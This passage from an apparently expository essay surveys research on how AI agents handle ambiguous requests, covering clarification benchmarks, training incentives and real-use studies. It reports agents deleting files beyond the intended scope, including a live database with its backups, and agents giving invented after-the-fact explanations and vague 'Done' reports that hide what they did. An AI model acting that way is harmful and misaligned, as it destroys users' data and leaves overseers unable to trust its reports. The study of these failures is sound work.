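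Later experiments cast doubt on what the models had detected. Researchers found that models could not reliably distinguish interference with their hidden states from manipulation of their input text. A model may therefore detect that something is odd without detecting that the source is internal. The same researchers re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well. As with Kazei's use of this control on probes, the lesson is that a self-report can be accurate without being based on the model's hidden states.

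For many purposes, it does not matter to the employee whether the agent examined its own state or only her words. If it correctly tells her that her request has two readings, the warning is equally useful either way. Privileged access matters more when the request alone does not contain the answer. An outsider can see that "Delete the old exports" is ambiguous, but cannot tell from those words which reading the agent has adopted or how firmly. The agent's own account of this is more useful than an outsider's guess only if something connects the account to the process that selects the files.

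### Explanations invented afterwards

A model can produce an explanation even when nothing connects what it says to the signals inside it. In November 2026, Landymore reported in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that a shopping agent had put four cartons of 18 eggs each in the cart of Matt Smith, an investor. He checked out and received 72 eggs. When he demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had no good answer and could find no note of why it had chosen four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in his photographed shopping list. Smith pointed out that the list had no line for eggs, and the agent wrote that in that case it had added them "without any reason".

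The first reply was the best of the three, because the agent looked for a record of its choice and reported that there wasn't one. The explanation that it misread a line was a guess, and a reasonable one, since misreading a list is a common way to end up with too many eggs. But the agent would presumably have found it just as plausible if the order had been someone else's. The final reply overcorrects, because the lack of a known reason does not show that there was none. Smith's screenshots cannot show what caused the order, and as far as anyone can tell, the agent could not identify the cause either.

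Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method had the same fault. In both cases, the explanation described how such a result usually comes about. If the employee finds the wrong files missing and asks why, the agent may tell her that it took "old" to mean more than 90 days. That could be true, or it could be the most natural explanation for a list of deleted files that are mostly old. If the agent admitted that it ignored her wishes, that would need the same scrutiny, because it can write an apology to fit any accusation.

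It would be better for the agent to write down, before it touches any files, that it takes "old exports" to mean those older than 90 days, and then work from that note. This makes it harder for the agent to invent an interpretation afterwards, and lets a tester check whether the note affects what the agent does. The tester copies the storage, changes the note to refer to the retired tool's files, and lets the agent continue on the copy. If the agent still deletes by date, the note did not control the deletion.

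## Noticing that a request is unclear and answering anyway

The company's agent may explain both readings of "Delete the old exports" when a tester asks whether the request is ambiguous, but when the employee gives it as a command, the agent may delete everything older than 90 days without mentioning the retired tool. Acting on one reading without telling the user that there was a choice is called a silent assumption. To find out how often models do this with requests they could have recognised as unclear, researchers compare how a model judges a request with how it responds to it.

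### Judging questions and answering them

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of trivia questions such as "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" Human annotators had found several meanings in 575 of them and only one in the other 425. Six of the models were GPT, two were Claude and two were Qwen. Most date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, GPT-4.1, is from early 2025.

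In one setting, the models answered the questions. In another, they labelled each question ambiguous or unambiguous, explained the label and listed any interpretations. In the third part of the study, GPT-5 nano marked whether each response from the first setting contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. A response could contain more than one of these.

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models correctly labelled between 60 and 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer instead, they typically did so more than 95 percent of the time. Seven of the ten asked a clarifying question about fewer than 1 percent of the ambiguous questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, at 4.9 percent. Su and Cardie conclude that models often know that a question is ambiguous but don't show it unless someone asks.

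GPT-5 nano's marks are not fully consistent. It marked 99.5 percent of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3 percent as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. About 99 percent should therefore count as plain answers, but it counted only 91.7 percent. Even if all the missing responses contained clarifying questions that GPT-5 nano failed to mark, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions.

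### How well the models could tell

A model that called every question ambiguous would label all 575 ambiguous questions correctly, even if it couldn't tell them from clear ones. The table therefore shows how often models called ambiguous questions ambiguous and how often they called clear questions ambiguous, for six of the models and on average for all ten. Balanced accuracy, calculated here from Su and Cardie's results, is the average of a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones, so tossing a coin would give 50 percent.

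| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 51% |
| Average of all ten | 62% | 49% | 56% |

GPT-4o had the best score on ambiguous questions, correctly labeling 462 of them, but it also labeled 263 clear questions ambiguous. Only 64 percent of the questions it labeled ambiguous were actually ambiguous, compared with 57.5 percent of the whole sample, so the label added little information. When the ambiguous questions were rewritten to have only one meaning, GPT-4o labeled 65 percent of the rewritten versions ambiguous too.

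Some of these apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because annotators can miss a meaning that a model finds. The judging instructions were also broad. They counted a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of many short questions that nobody would misunderstand.

Even so, "knowing" is too strong a word for what most of these models showed. They were only slightly more likely to call an ambiguous question ambiguous than a clear one. They rarely asked for clarification, and their requests did not follow even this weak tendency. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4 percent of the clear questions, slightly more than on the ambiguous ones, and Qwen2.5 14B showed the same pattern. As the previous section described, probes on the hidden states of other models separated AmbigQA's questions from their rewrites far better,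 but they may have done so by picking up surface features. The models did answer questions they had called ambiguous, but those judgments were mostly suspicions, and often mistaken.

### The effect of supplied documents

Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54 to 67 percent on clear questions and from 46 to 55 percent on ambiguous ones. With the passages, the models asked even fewer clarifying questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9 to 2.4 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3 to 0.3 percent.

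In the judging setting, most models called more questions clear when given the passages. On average, the share of clear questions that models called ambiguous fell from 49 to 38 percent, and the share of ambiguous questions they called ambiguous fell from 62 to 59 percent. The passages still helped a little overall, raising average balanced accuracy from 56 to 60 percent. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable and do not use them to look for other meanings. That fits most of the results, but GPT-3.5 Turbo called more questions of both kinds ambiguous.

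The company's agent is in a similar position when it opens the storage and finds 4,000 files older than 90 days. The list is all it needs to carry out reading A, so the request may seem clear when it is not.

### When the prompt allows a question

The low rate of clarifying questions may also be partly due to the models following instructions. A quiz contestant who notices that a question has two meanings will usually answer it anyway, because that is what the quizmaster wants. Su and Cardie say that in the answering setting the model is asked to answer the question "directly". They print the prompt for judging ambiguity but not the one for answering, so its exact wording is unknown.

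Results in an appendix to the study suggest that obedience isn't the whole explanation. The appendix gives the models' accuracy under a setting called "refuse if ambiguous", which it does not explain. GPT-4.1 got 52.0 percent of the ambiguous questions right under this setting, compared with 53.2 percent in the main test. If the setting told models to refuse ambiguous questions, GPT-4.1 mostly answered anyway. If it had refused the three quarters of these questions that it called ambiguous in the judging test, it could have got at most a quarter of the full set right.

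*ClarifyMT-Bench* gives stronger evidence that the prompt matters. Luo and colleagues told ten models from 2024 and 2025 to answer clear requests, to ask a question about unclear ones, and to begin each reply by stating whether it was an answer or a question. Every conversation opened with an unclear request, so the models should have asked a question first, and they did so between 53 and 89 percent of the time. Both studies tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model had asked for clarification on about 0.3 percent of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions, but here they asked for it on about 78 and 87 percent of the opening requests, respectively.

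The requests were different, and one such as "Help me write a report" is more obviously incomplete than most trivia questions, but that can hardly explain a rate more than 200 times as high. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of clarification over several turns, also found that simple prompt changes substantially altered when models asked and when they stopped. So a model's rate of asking means little unless we know what its instructions were.

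Only the later turns of *ClarifyMT-Bench* can show whether a model asks only when it should, because every opening request was unclear. Luo and colleagues expanded 1,020 requests into 6,120 conversations by simulating six types of user for each. One type gives the missing details exactly, and another refuses, with replies such as "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine." The model should answer after either of these. The other four types are vague, change the subject, contradict themselves or say something false, and the model should generally ask them again.

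All ten models did worse on the second turn than on the first. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 87 percent correct on the first turn to 51 on the second and 21 on the third, apparently because it stopped asking questions too soon. Luo and colleagues describe a general tendency for models to ask too few questions as a conversation goes on. Their figures support this for most of the models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did better on the third turn than on the second.

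The models made the opposite mistake with users who refused to clarify. Seven of the ten chose the right action less than half the time with these users, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 14.5 percent of the time. Qwen2.5 7B did best with them, at 73 percent, but worst with users who were vague or contradicted themselves. Some models are more inclined to ask and others to answer, which helps with some users and hurts with others. A high rate of asking is therefore no better evidence of understanding than a low one, unless the model asks when a question is needed.

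### Research agents in 2026

People now use deep research agents, which plan a series of searches, read the results and write long reports with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) reports how three such agents respond when a request leaves out something the user needs.

To find out what people leave out, Wen and colleagues collected requests that three junior researchers had made to a research agent and rephrased after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases the final version contained information missing from the first. The users had most often left out the scope, such as a period, place or population (45 percent), followed by exact technical terms (37 percent) and preferences about the answer (33 percent). Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three research benchmarks, and checked the results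 by hand.

The agents' instructions did not mention that a request might be incomplete. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the agents' behaviour into three classes, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses. "Ask" means the agent asked for clarification and did not answer. "Assume" means it acknowledged the gap, stated an assumption and went on. "Unaware" means it went on without any sign of having noticed the gap. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks when all three kinds of detail were missing.

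| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification more often than any other model in Su and Cardie's test, although its instructions didn't suggest doing so. But it rarely asked when only one detail was missing. When the scope was removed, it asked in at most 1.7 percent of cases. The agents filled the gaps largely from what they had learned in training. As more details were removed from a request, a larger share of their search terms came from neither the request nor the documents they had found.

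In one example, the full question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the reference to the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the requirements of the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the study, citations supported the answers to incomplete questions at least as well as the answers to full ones, so checking the sources would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

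Calling the agent "unaware" is harsh here, because the shortened question makes good sense as a question about bleeding in general, and nothing in it shows that the user had tonsils in mind. The label is also based only on what the agent wrote in its reasoning and report, so it describes unstated assumptions. An agent could notice the gap without writing it down. The study also does not report how often the agents asked for clarification when given the complete questions, so it does not show whether GPT-5.4 asked specifically when information was missing. DR Tulu had a further reason not to ask, because the public version that the junior researchers used could not take a follow-up message.

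In three of four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents mentioned a gap mainly when it was severe, and could often guess correctly when it was mild. If so, the comparison does not show that stating an assumption is harmful.

### Agents that are told to ask

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can work out what a client wants, and it includes the newest models in these studies. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some files. A second model is given the full requirements and plays the client, and a third checks the client's replies before the agent sees them. The agent can ask any number of questions and decides when to stop.

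The test then continues in two separate copies. In one, the agent builds the software without further help and passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, with half marks for partly correct answers. There are 512 questions across all the tasks. Keeping the copies separate prevents the questions from revealing requirements that the agent had missed.

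| Model | Tasks passed | Score on questions about the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

Three further models passed between 49 and 55 percent of the tasks. With only 100 tasks, the order of the top models is uncertain.

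Asking the client questions helped a great deal. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 percent of the tasks when it could not talk to the client, 49 percent after asking questions, and 75 percent when it received the complete requirements at the start. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5, 39 and 71 percent. The difference between the last two figures for each model is due to what the agent failed to find out. Since both models failed at least a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, a failed task does not by itself show that an agent misunderstood the client.

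The agents stopped asking too early. When they stopped, the client had fully disclosed an average of 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents could have asked more questions, so in effect they had decided that they knew enough. Sometimes they did, because they could work out other requirements from the files or from partial replies. But they asked questions and still ended up with incomplete requirements, which suggests that they often did not know what they had missed.

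Even after the client fully explained a requirement, the agents did not always understand it. Between 2.8 and 6.4 percent of their answers about such requirements were wrong, and others were incomplete. Two models could also question the client while writing the code, but this did not help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed only 26 percent of the tasks this way, and GLM-5.3 Flash 13 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later replies.

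*SWE-Clar* explicitly instructs the agent to clarify important details. Its results therefore show how well GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can ask questions when told to, but not whether either would, without that instruction, question the employee who types only "Delete the old exports."

### Why training may favour an answer

Developers usually turn a text predictor into an assistant in two stages. The model first learns to imitate examples of good replies. It then learns from people's preferences between replies to the same message. Often, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Researchers have proposed three ways this process, or the tests used alongside it, could discourage the assistant from asking clarifying questions.

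**Graders may prefer complete answers.** Someone comparing "I have deleted 4,000 old exports" with "Do you mean by age or by tool?" may choose the first because it looks finished. There is good evidence that reward models have a related preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several of them and found that all significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty. Their accuracy at picking out correct answers also fell by 22.6 percent on average when those answers expressed uncertainty. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for finding out what reward models respond to, identified a preference for replies that answer the request plainly and at once. These results support the explanation only indirectly, because a hedged answer is not a clarifying question.

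In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) gave models the beginning of real conversations in which one person was teaching, persuading or comforting another, and had the models write the next turn. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". The models' turns were on average 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain any of these. They also compared stages of training, and concluded that imitation training did not narrow this gap and that preference training widened it.

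The evidence about clarifying questions is more limited. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3 percent of their turns. A version of Mistral did so in 0.5 percent of turns after imitation training and 0.9 percent after preference training, a difference well within the margin of error. Preference training may have made the model ask fewer follow-up questions, which fell from 20 to 16 percent, but clarifying questions were already rare before it began.

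**Benchmarks may give no credit for asking a question.** Li, Wu and Chang (2026) argue in *ClarEval* that standard coding tests encourage agents to guess what the user wants. If a test gives one point for the right result and nothing for anything else, an agent that gives one reading of a request a probability of 0.8 can expect 0.8 points for acting on it and none for asking. Guessing would still score better than asking at a probability of 0.01. If the test lets the user reply, the agent can expect nearly a full point for asking, minus any penalty for the extra turn. Developers who compete on tests that give no credit for asking plausibly end up with models that guess, but *ClarEval* does not test whether this has happened.

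**Judging one turn at a time may hide the problems a wrong guess causes later.** The person comparing replies usually sees only the conversation so far and the next reply, before a good question has produced anything useful or a wrong guess has caused any trouble. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposes this explanation but calls it speculation.

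They tested a remedy in which a simulated user answers each clarifying question and the model then replies again. The question is preferred to a direct answer only if this final reply is better at giving users what they wanted, which discourages needless questions. If one employee means reading A and another means reading B, deleting by age satisfies only one of them. Asking first can satisfy both, so the question is preferred.

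Zhang, Knox and Choi compared looking one turn ahead with an existing reward model that had learned from single turns. They tested three small models from 2023 and 2024 on AmbigQA, all of which had first learned to ask a question every time. They measured F1, which rises when a model gives more of the answers that different users want and falls when it gives wrong ones. Looking one turn ahead produced F1 scores of 33 to 37, compared with 28 to 31 for the single-turn reward model. This shows that single-turn judgements are worse at picking out useful questions. Because every model always asked, the comparison can't show whether those judgements are why commercial assistants rarely ask.

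### What training to ask has achieved

Several groups have since trained models to ask by rewarding them for good questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) did this for underspecified software tasks, with rewards based on which missing information affects success and whether a user is likely to be able to supply it. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, matched GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions, and reached 88 percent of the performance possible with a full specification. Since the model is small, this suggests that models can learn to ask well separately from general ability.

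The other methods differ mainly in what they reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards questions that recover missing information, so questions that only sound attentive earn nothing. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), on questions about images, penalises a model for rephrasing the user's question and rewards it for asking about the missing context. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question.

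Models can sometimes make this decision better without retraining. Luo and colleagues split it into five calls to the same model: extracting what the user has said, inferring what type of user it is, tracking what is missing, choosing an action and carrying it out. The share of correct decisions on their benchmark rose from 71 to 88 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58 to 88 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. They designed the method around the benchmark's six types of user, so it might work less well with real people.

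Despite this work, clarifying behaviour "remains scarce in practice", according to *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026). Teaching a model when to ask has also proved harder than teaching it to ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained a version of Llama 2 to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. It asked about 56 percent of the time, but its choices matched human labels of which users' questions were ambiguous only 53.7 percent of the time. Choosing at random, but asking equally often, would have matched 52.1 percent of the time. A separate model trained only to decide when to ask reached 59.0 percent.

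The human labels may be the wrong target, because a question that is clear to people can still leave a model uncertain. The trained model also got more answers right than the alternatives and was better at recognising when it could safely answer, with 61.9 percent accuracy against 55.4 percent for random choice. But an assistant that learned to ask in this way would direct many of its questions to users who had already been clear.

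## What follows when a guess is presented as understanding

Suppose the employee types "Delete the old exports" and means reading B, the files made by the retired tool. Her agent acts on reading A and deletes everything older than 90 days. Reading A covers roughly 4,000 files and reading B roughly 3,500, with 3,200 files in both. The agent deletes 800 files that she wanted to keep and keeps 300 that she wanted to delete.

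### From the guess to the loss

The agent reports, "Done. I've removed the old exports and freed 40 GB." The report repeats the user's phrase "the old exports" without identifying the files, so she can't tell which ones are gone. But it is prompt and fluent, so she concludes that the agent understood her.

The next day she asks the agent to do the same with the backups. In its working notes, which she has not read, the agent has described the first job as deleting exports older than 90 days. It applies that rule again and deletes the backup copies of the 800 files. The agent has turned its guess about one word into a rule for later work, and she has lost the easiest way to undo the mistake.

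She might check the result. If she picks five deleted files at random, there is about a one in three chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) that all five came from the retired tool and she finds nothing wrong. More probably she opens the retired tool's folder, finds the 300 files still there, and writes "You missed some." The agent apologises and deletes them. She thinks the problem is fixed, because she could see only the files it had wrongly kept. She will discover the loss when somebody needs one of the 800 it wrongly deleted, perhaps months later.

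Abbaschian cites Lucy Suchman's 1987 work on how unequal access to information obstructs repair. Here the agent has a record of the rule it applied and the employee knows which files she had in mind, but neither has told the other. If the agent's report had mentioned the 90 days, she could have caught the error at once.

A similar loss occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that three months of customer data vanished in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. According to Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the agent was reportedly working on a task meant for a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The instruction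 did not confine it to that copy, and the agent deleted the live database along with its backups. News reports cannot establish how the agent interpreted its task, so the case illustrates the harm from a wrong scope better than the cause.

### Early answers that steer later ones

The request about the backups went wrong because the agent built on its own earlier guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when they receive a request piece by piece. They split each of 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. In one conversation, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every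 15 minutes. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

Fifteen models took part in more than 200,000 conversations, and all of them did worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The average drop was 39 percent. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95 percent of their original performance, so splitting the instruction did little harm in itself. The models became much less consistent, but only somewhat less able. Their best runs were 16 percent worse, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

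Laban and colleagues trace much of this to models offering complete solutions before they had the necessary information. The models filled the gaps with assumptions, then relied too heavily on these early solutions when more information arrived. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

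One variation shows that the earlier conversation itself hurts performance. On four of the tasks, the simulated user ended by restating everything in a single message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 out of 100, but it scored 90.9 when given the same information with no earlier conversation. Likewise, an employee who finally spells out her whole request may get a worse result than if she had sent it in a new conversation.

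These models date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* with five models, including some newer ones. All five still lost performance, with losses ranging from 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 lost 16 points. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar loss in question answering, whether or not the model could look up documents.

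Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the loss. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as they were, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Across all tasks, scores rose by an average of 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss. They rose by 22 points when the model had to call software functions but fell by 13 when it had to write code, presumably because its earlier code was a useful draft.

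In a further test, they took conversations that had clearly gone wrong and blanked one reply at a time. In 48 percent of the conversations with a right or wrong answer, blanking one of the replies turned failure into success. This figure overstates the effect a little, because they tried several replies in each conversation and a model's results vary even when nothing changes. In a control with Qwen3-14B, editing a reply gained about 8 points more than only regenerating the rest of the conversation. A model's early replies therefore cause some of the loss, but apparently not all of it.

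### Commands with a detail missing

An agent that runs commands can do damage on the first turn. Ji and colleagues tested this in operations work (releasing software and keeping it running). They built 69 tasks, such as deleting a stale branch of a project or restarting a service, and worded each instruction in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the operation (four levels) and the object (four levels), and in whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared, live system (two levels). The files, tools and correct action stayed the same.

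The researchers ran five combinations of model and coding tool, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, with no human approving individual commands. A program compared the system before and after each run and recorded a crossed boundary if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

The agent crossed a boundary in 27 to 46 percent of all runs, depending on the combination. The study's more prominent figure, 56 to 68 percent, covers only the runs in which the agent acted. The table shows how often an agent that acted did the right thing and nothing more.

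| What the wording varied | Clearest or safest wording | Vaguest or riskiest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Object | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| How far a mistake would spread | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Failure to identify the object mattered most. When the object was clear, the agents could often work out a vaguely worded operation. The vaguest wordings used phrases such as "the old one", which fitted several candidates, and "Delete the old exports" has the same fault. An agent that acts on such a phrase can be right only by luck or by a good inference from context, so the low success rate is partly due to the test's design. The more telling result is that the agents still acted in 36 to 81 percent of these runs.

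Agents also did too much when a request left out its object. For example, an agent that doesn't know which file to delete may delete all the candidates. Of the runs in which agents acted, 31 percent went beyond the necessary scope when the object was clearest, and 87 percent did when it was vaguest.

In the last row of the table, Ji and colleagues changed how dangerous a mistake would be rather than leaving out how far the agent may go, so the row does not show that scope is unimportant. Signs of danger barely affected the agents, which acted in 65.5 percent of runs where a mistake would stay contained and 64.0 percent where it would spread. A careful colleague would hesitate more before touching a live system. These rates do not predict how often such accidents happen, because the test used fairly small models, disabled the approval step that many companies keep, and relied on wordings the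 researchers chose themselves.

### Friction in real conversations

Researchers have to look at real use to find out what happens when people write their own requests. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The Stanford University researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran their questions through Clio, a tool that uses a model to label each conversation and releases only totals for groups.

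They looked for friction, which they define as anything in the conversation that slows a user's progress, and found it in 49.7 percent of conversations. The model labelled the cause as follows:

| Cause | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| User, nearly always by leaving something out | 19.4% |
| Model, mostly through limits on what it can do or invented facts | 38.6% |
| Both, when the user left something out and the model misread the request | 42.0% |

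Missing information played a part in about 61 percent of the conversations with friction, or 30 percent of all conversations. The largest group fits the pattern of the exports, except that these users noticed something was wrong or the conversation otherwise revealed it. The division of blame is less certain, because the labelling model had the whole conversation as input, and it is easy to call a request incomplete once a misreading has shown what it lacked. An equally vague request that the answering model happened to interpret correctly would not appear in the table.

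The labels also need caution. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten public conversations, where the labelling model at first agreed with them 56 percent of the time. They then revised the questions' wording until the model agreed with them on all ten. Because they used those same ten conversations to make the revisions, the perfect agreement is weak evidence that the model labelled the other quarter of a million conversations correctly, and the researchers could not check those.

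Users tried to fix the problem in 79 percent of the conversations with friction. About half of all responses were direct repairs, in which the user corrected the model or supplied what was missing, and these led to a productive outcome 61.8 percent of the time. Questions that probed for a misunderstanding led to one slightly more often, at 67.1 percent. Productive outcomes were most common when users challenged the model's reasoning (81.5 percent), asked for something simpler (80.3 percent) or corrected a factual error (76.8 percent).

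Rewording the same request worked less well than correcting the error directly. This makes sense if the model has settled on a wrong reading, since new words that fit both readings don't rule it out. If the employee writes "Please clear out the outdated exports", the agent still can't tell which files she means. She could identify them by writing "I meant the retired tool's files". But the comparison doesn't prove that direct correction causes better results, because people can correct an error directly only when they have identified it, and those may be the easier cases.

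*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The study excluded Anthropic's agent products. It counted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27 percent of these episodes, and in 44 percent of those misreadings the request had left out something important. In one case, a developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination and got a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. In other episodes, agents broke instructions they had clearly received, which is a different problem.

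### Mistakes that nobody reports

Tang and colleagues counted a misunderstanding only if the developer objected to it, and Shao and colleagues counted one only if it left some trace in the conversation. Neither study would include the case of the employee who thanks her agent and logs off without noticing that 800 files are missing.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for such cases in 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, using newer and more capable models to find signs of failure. By their count, 62,557 conversations contained a failure, and in 79 percent of these the user gave no open sign of trouble. In one common type, which they call the silent mismatch, the AI gives a plausible answer that serves a different goal from the user's. Silent mismatches occurred in more conversations than all the clearly visible failures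 combined. They were especially associated with creative writing, while visible failures were most associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

The 79 percent figure is probably less alarming than it looks. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain about the answer. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50 percent. The most frequent type of failure was an abrupt, unexplained end to the conversation, but satisfied users also leave without saying goodbye. The labelling model's judgment that an answer missed the user's goal also depends on a guess about what the user meant.

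Experiments avoid this last problem. Laban and colleagues and Ji and colleagues knew the correct result before the model started, so they could count errors that no user would have noticed. They could also change one detail and see the effect. They could not measure how often people write such requests, or how often someone notices the error in time. Logs give some idea of how common the requests are, but they cannot establish how often people notice the errors, because an unnoticed error and a correct guess can leave identical records.

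### The case for guessing

Most requests leave something out, and an assistant that asked about every omission would be unbearable. Shao and colleagues rated how precisely users wrote on a scale from 1 to 6, and the most common score was 2. Yet half of the conversations showed no friction. Some of these conversations must contain unnoticed mistakes, but most probably don't, which suggests that models usually fill the gaps acceptably.

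Models also seem to be getting better at guessing. Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single messages, and failures fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, silent assumptions fell only from 15.8 to 10.0 percent of answers. If the labels are right, newer models still make many silent assumptions, but fewer of these end in failure.

Wrong guesses often do little harm, too. In 90.5 percent of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' study, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. The developer who wanted numbered pages saw the scrolling page and could ask for a change, which may have been quicker than answering a list of questions first. A visible draft partly replaces a clarifying question because it shows the user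 how the agent interpreted the request.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) makes a similar argument against Laban and colleagues. It argues that early assumptions and tentative answers are not simply errors, and that the simulated users were unrealistically passive because they never corrected a wrong assumption. A real user who saw the model leave melting snowballs out of its calculation would probably point it out. The objection is fair only for assumptions that users can see. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4o, even after a full restatement of the task, did worse than it did with no earlier conversation.

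Some users leave details out and delegate the decisions to the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, calls this type of user the vague requester. Users in the study corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 percent of turns. Even so, a model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave 87.5 percent of sessions at least 50, which suggests that users can correct an agent often and still get the work done.

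Users keeping an agent's code is weak evidence that the agent guessed well. When agents wrote nearly all the code that users saved, users kept 65 percent of what the agent produced, compared with 56 percent when people and agents wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could mean better code or less careful checking. The sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as the shared ones, so less careful checking is a real possibility.

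The case for guessing therefore depends on whether the user can see the guess and undo it. The user could do both with the numbered pages, but can do neither with the exports once the backups are gone. Users also can't count on the agent to catch its own mistakes. In the episodes that Tang and colleagues could see resolved, the agent corrected itself without prompting in 3 percent and only after the developer objected in 91 percent.

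## When a system should ask, infer or assume

An agent can use decision theory to judge when a guess is good enough, by comparing the expected outcome of asking with that of not asking.

### What a question is worth

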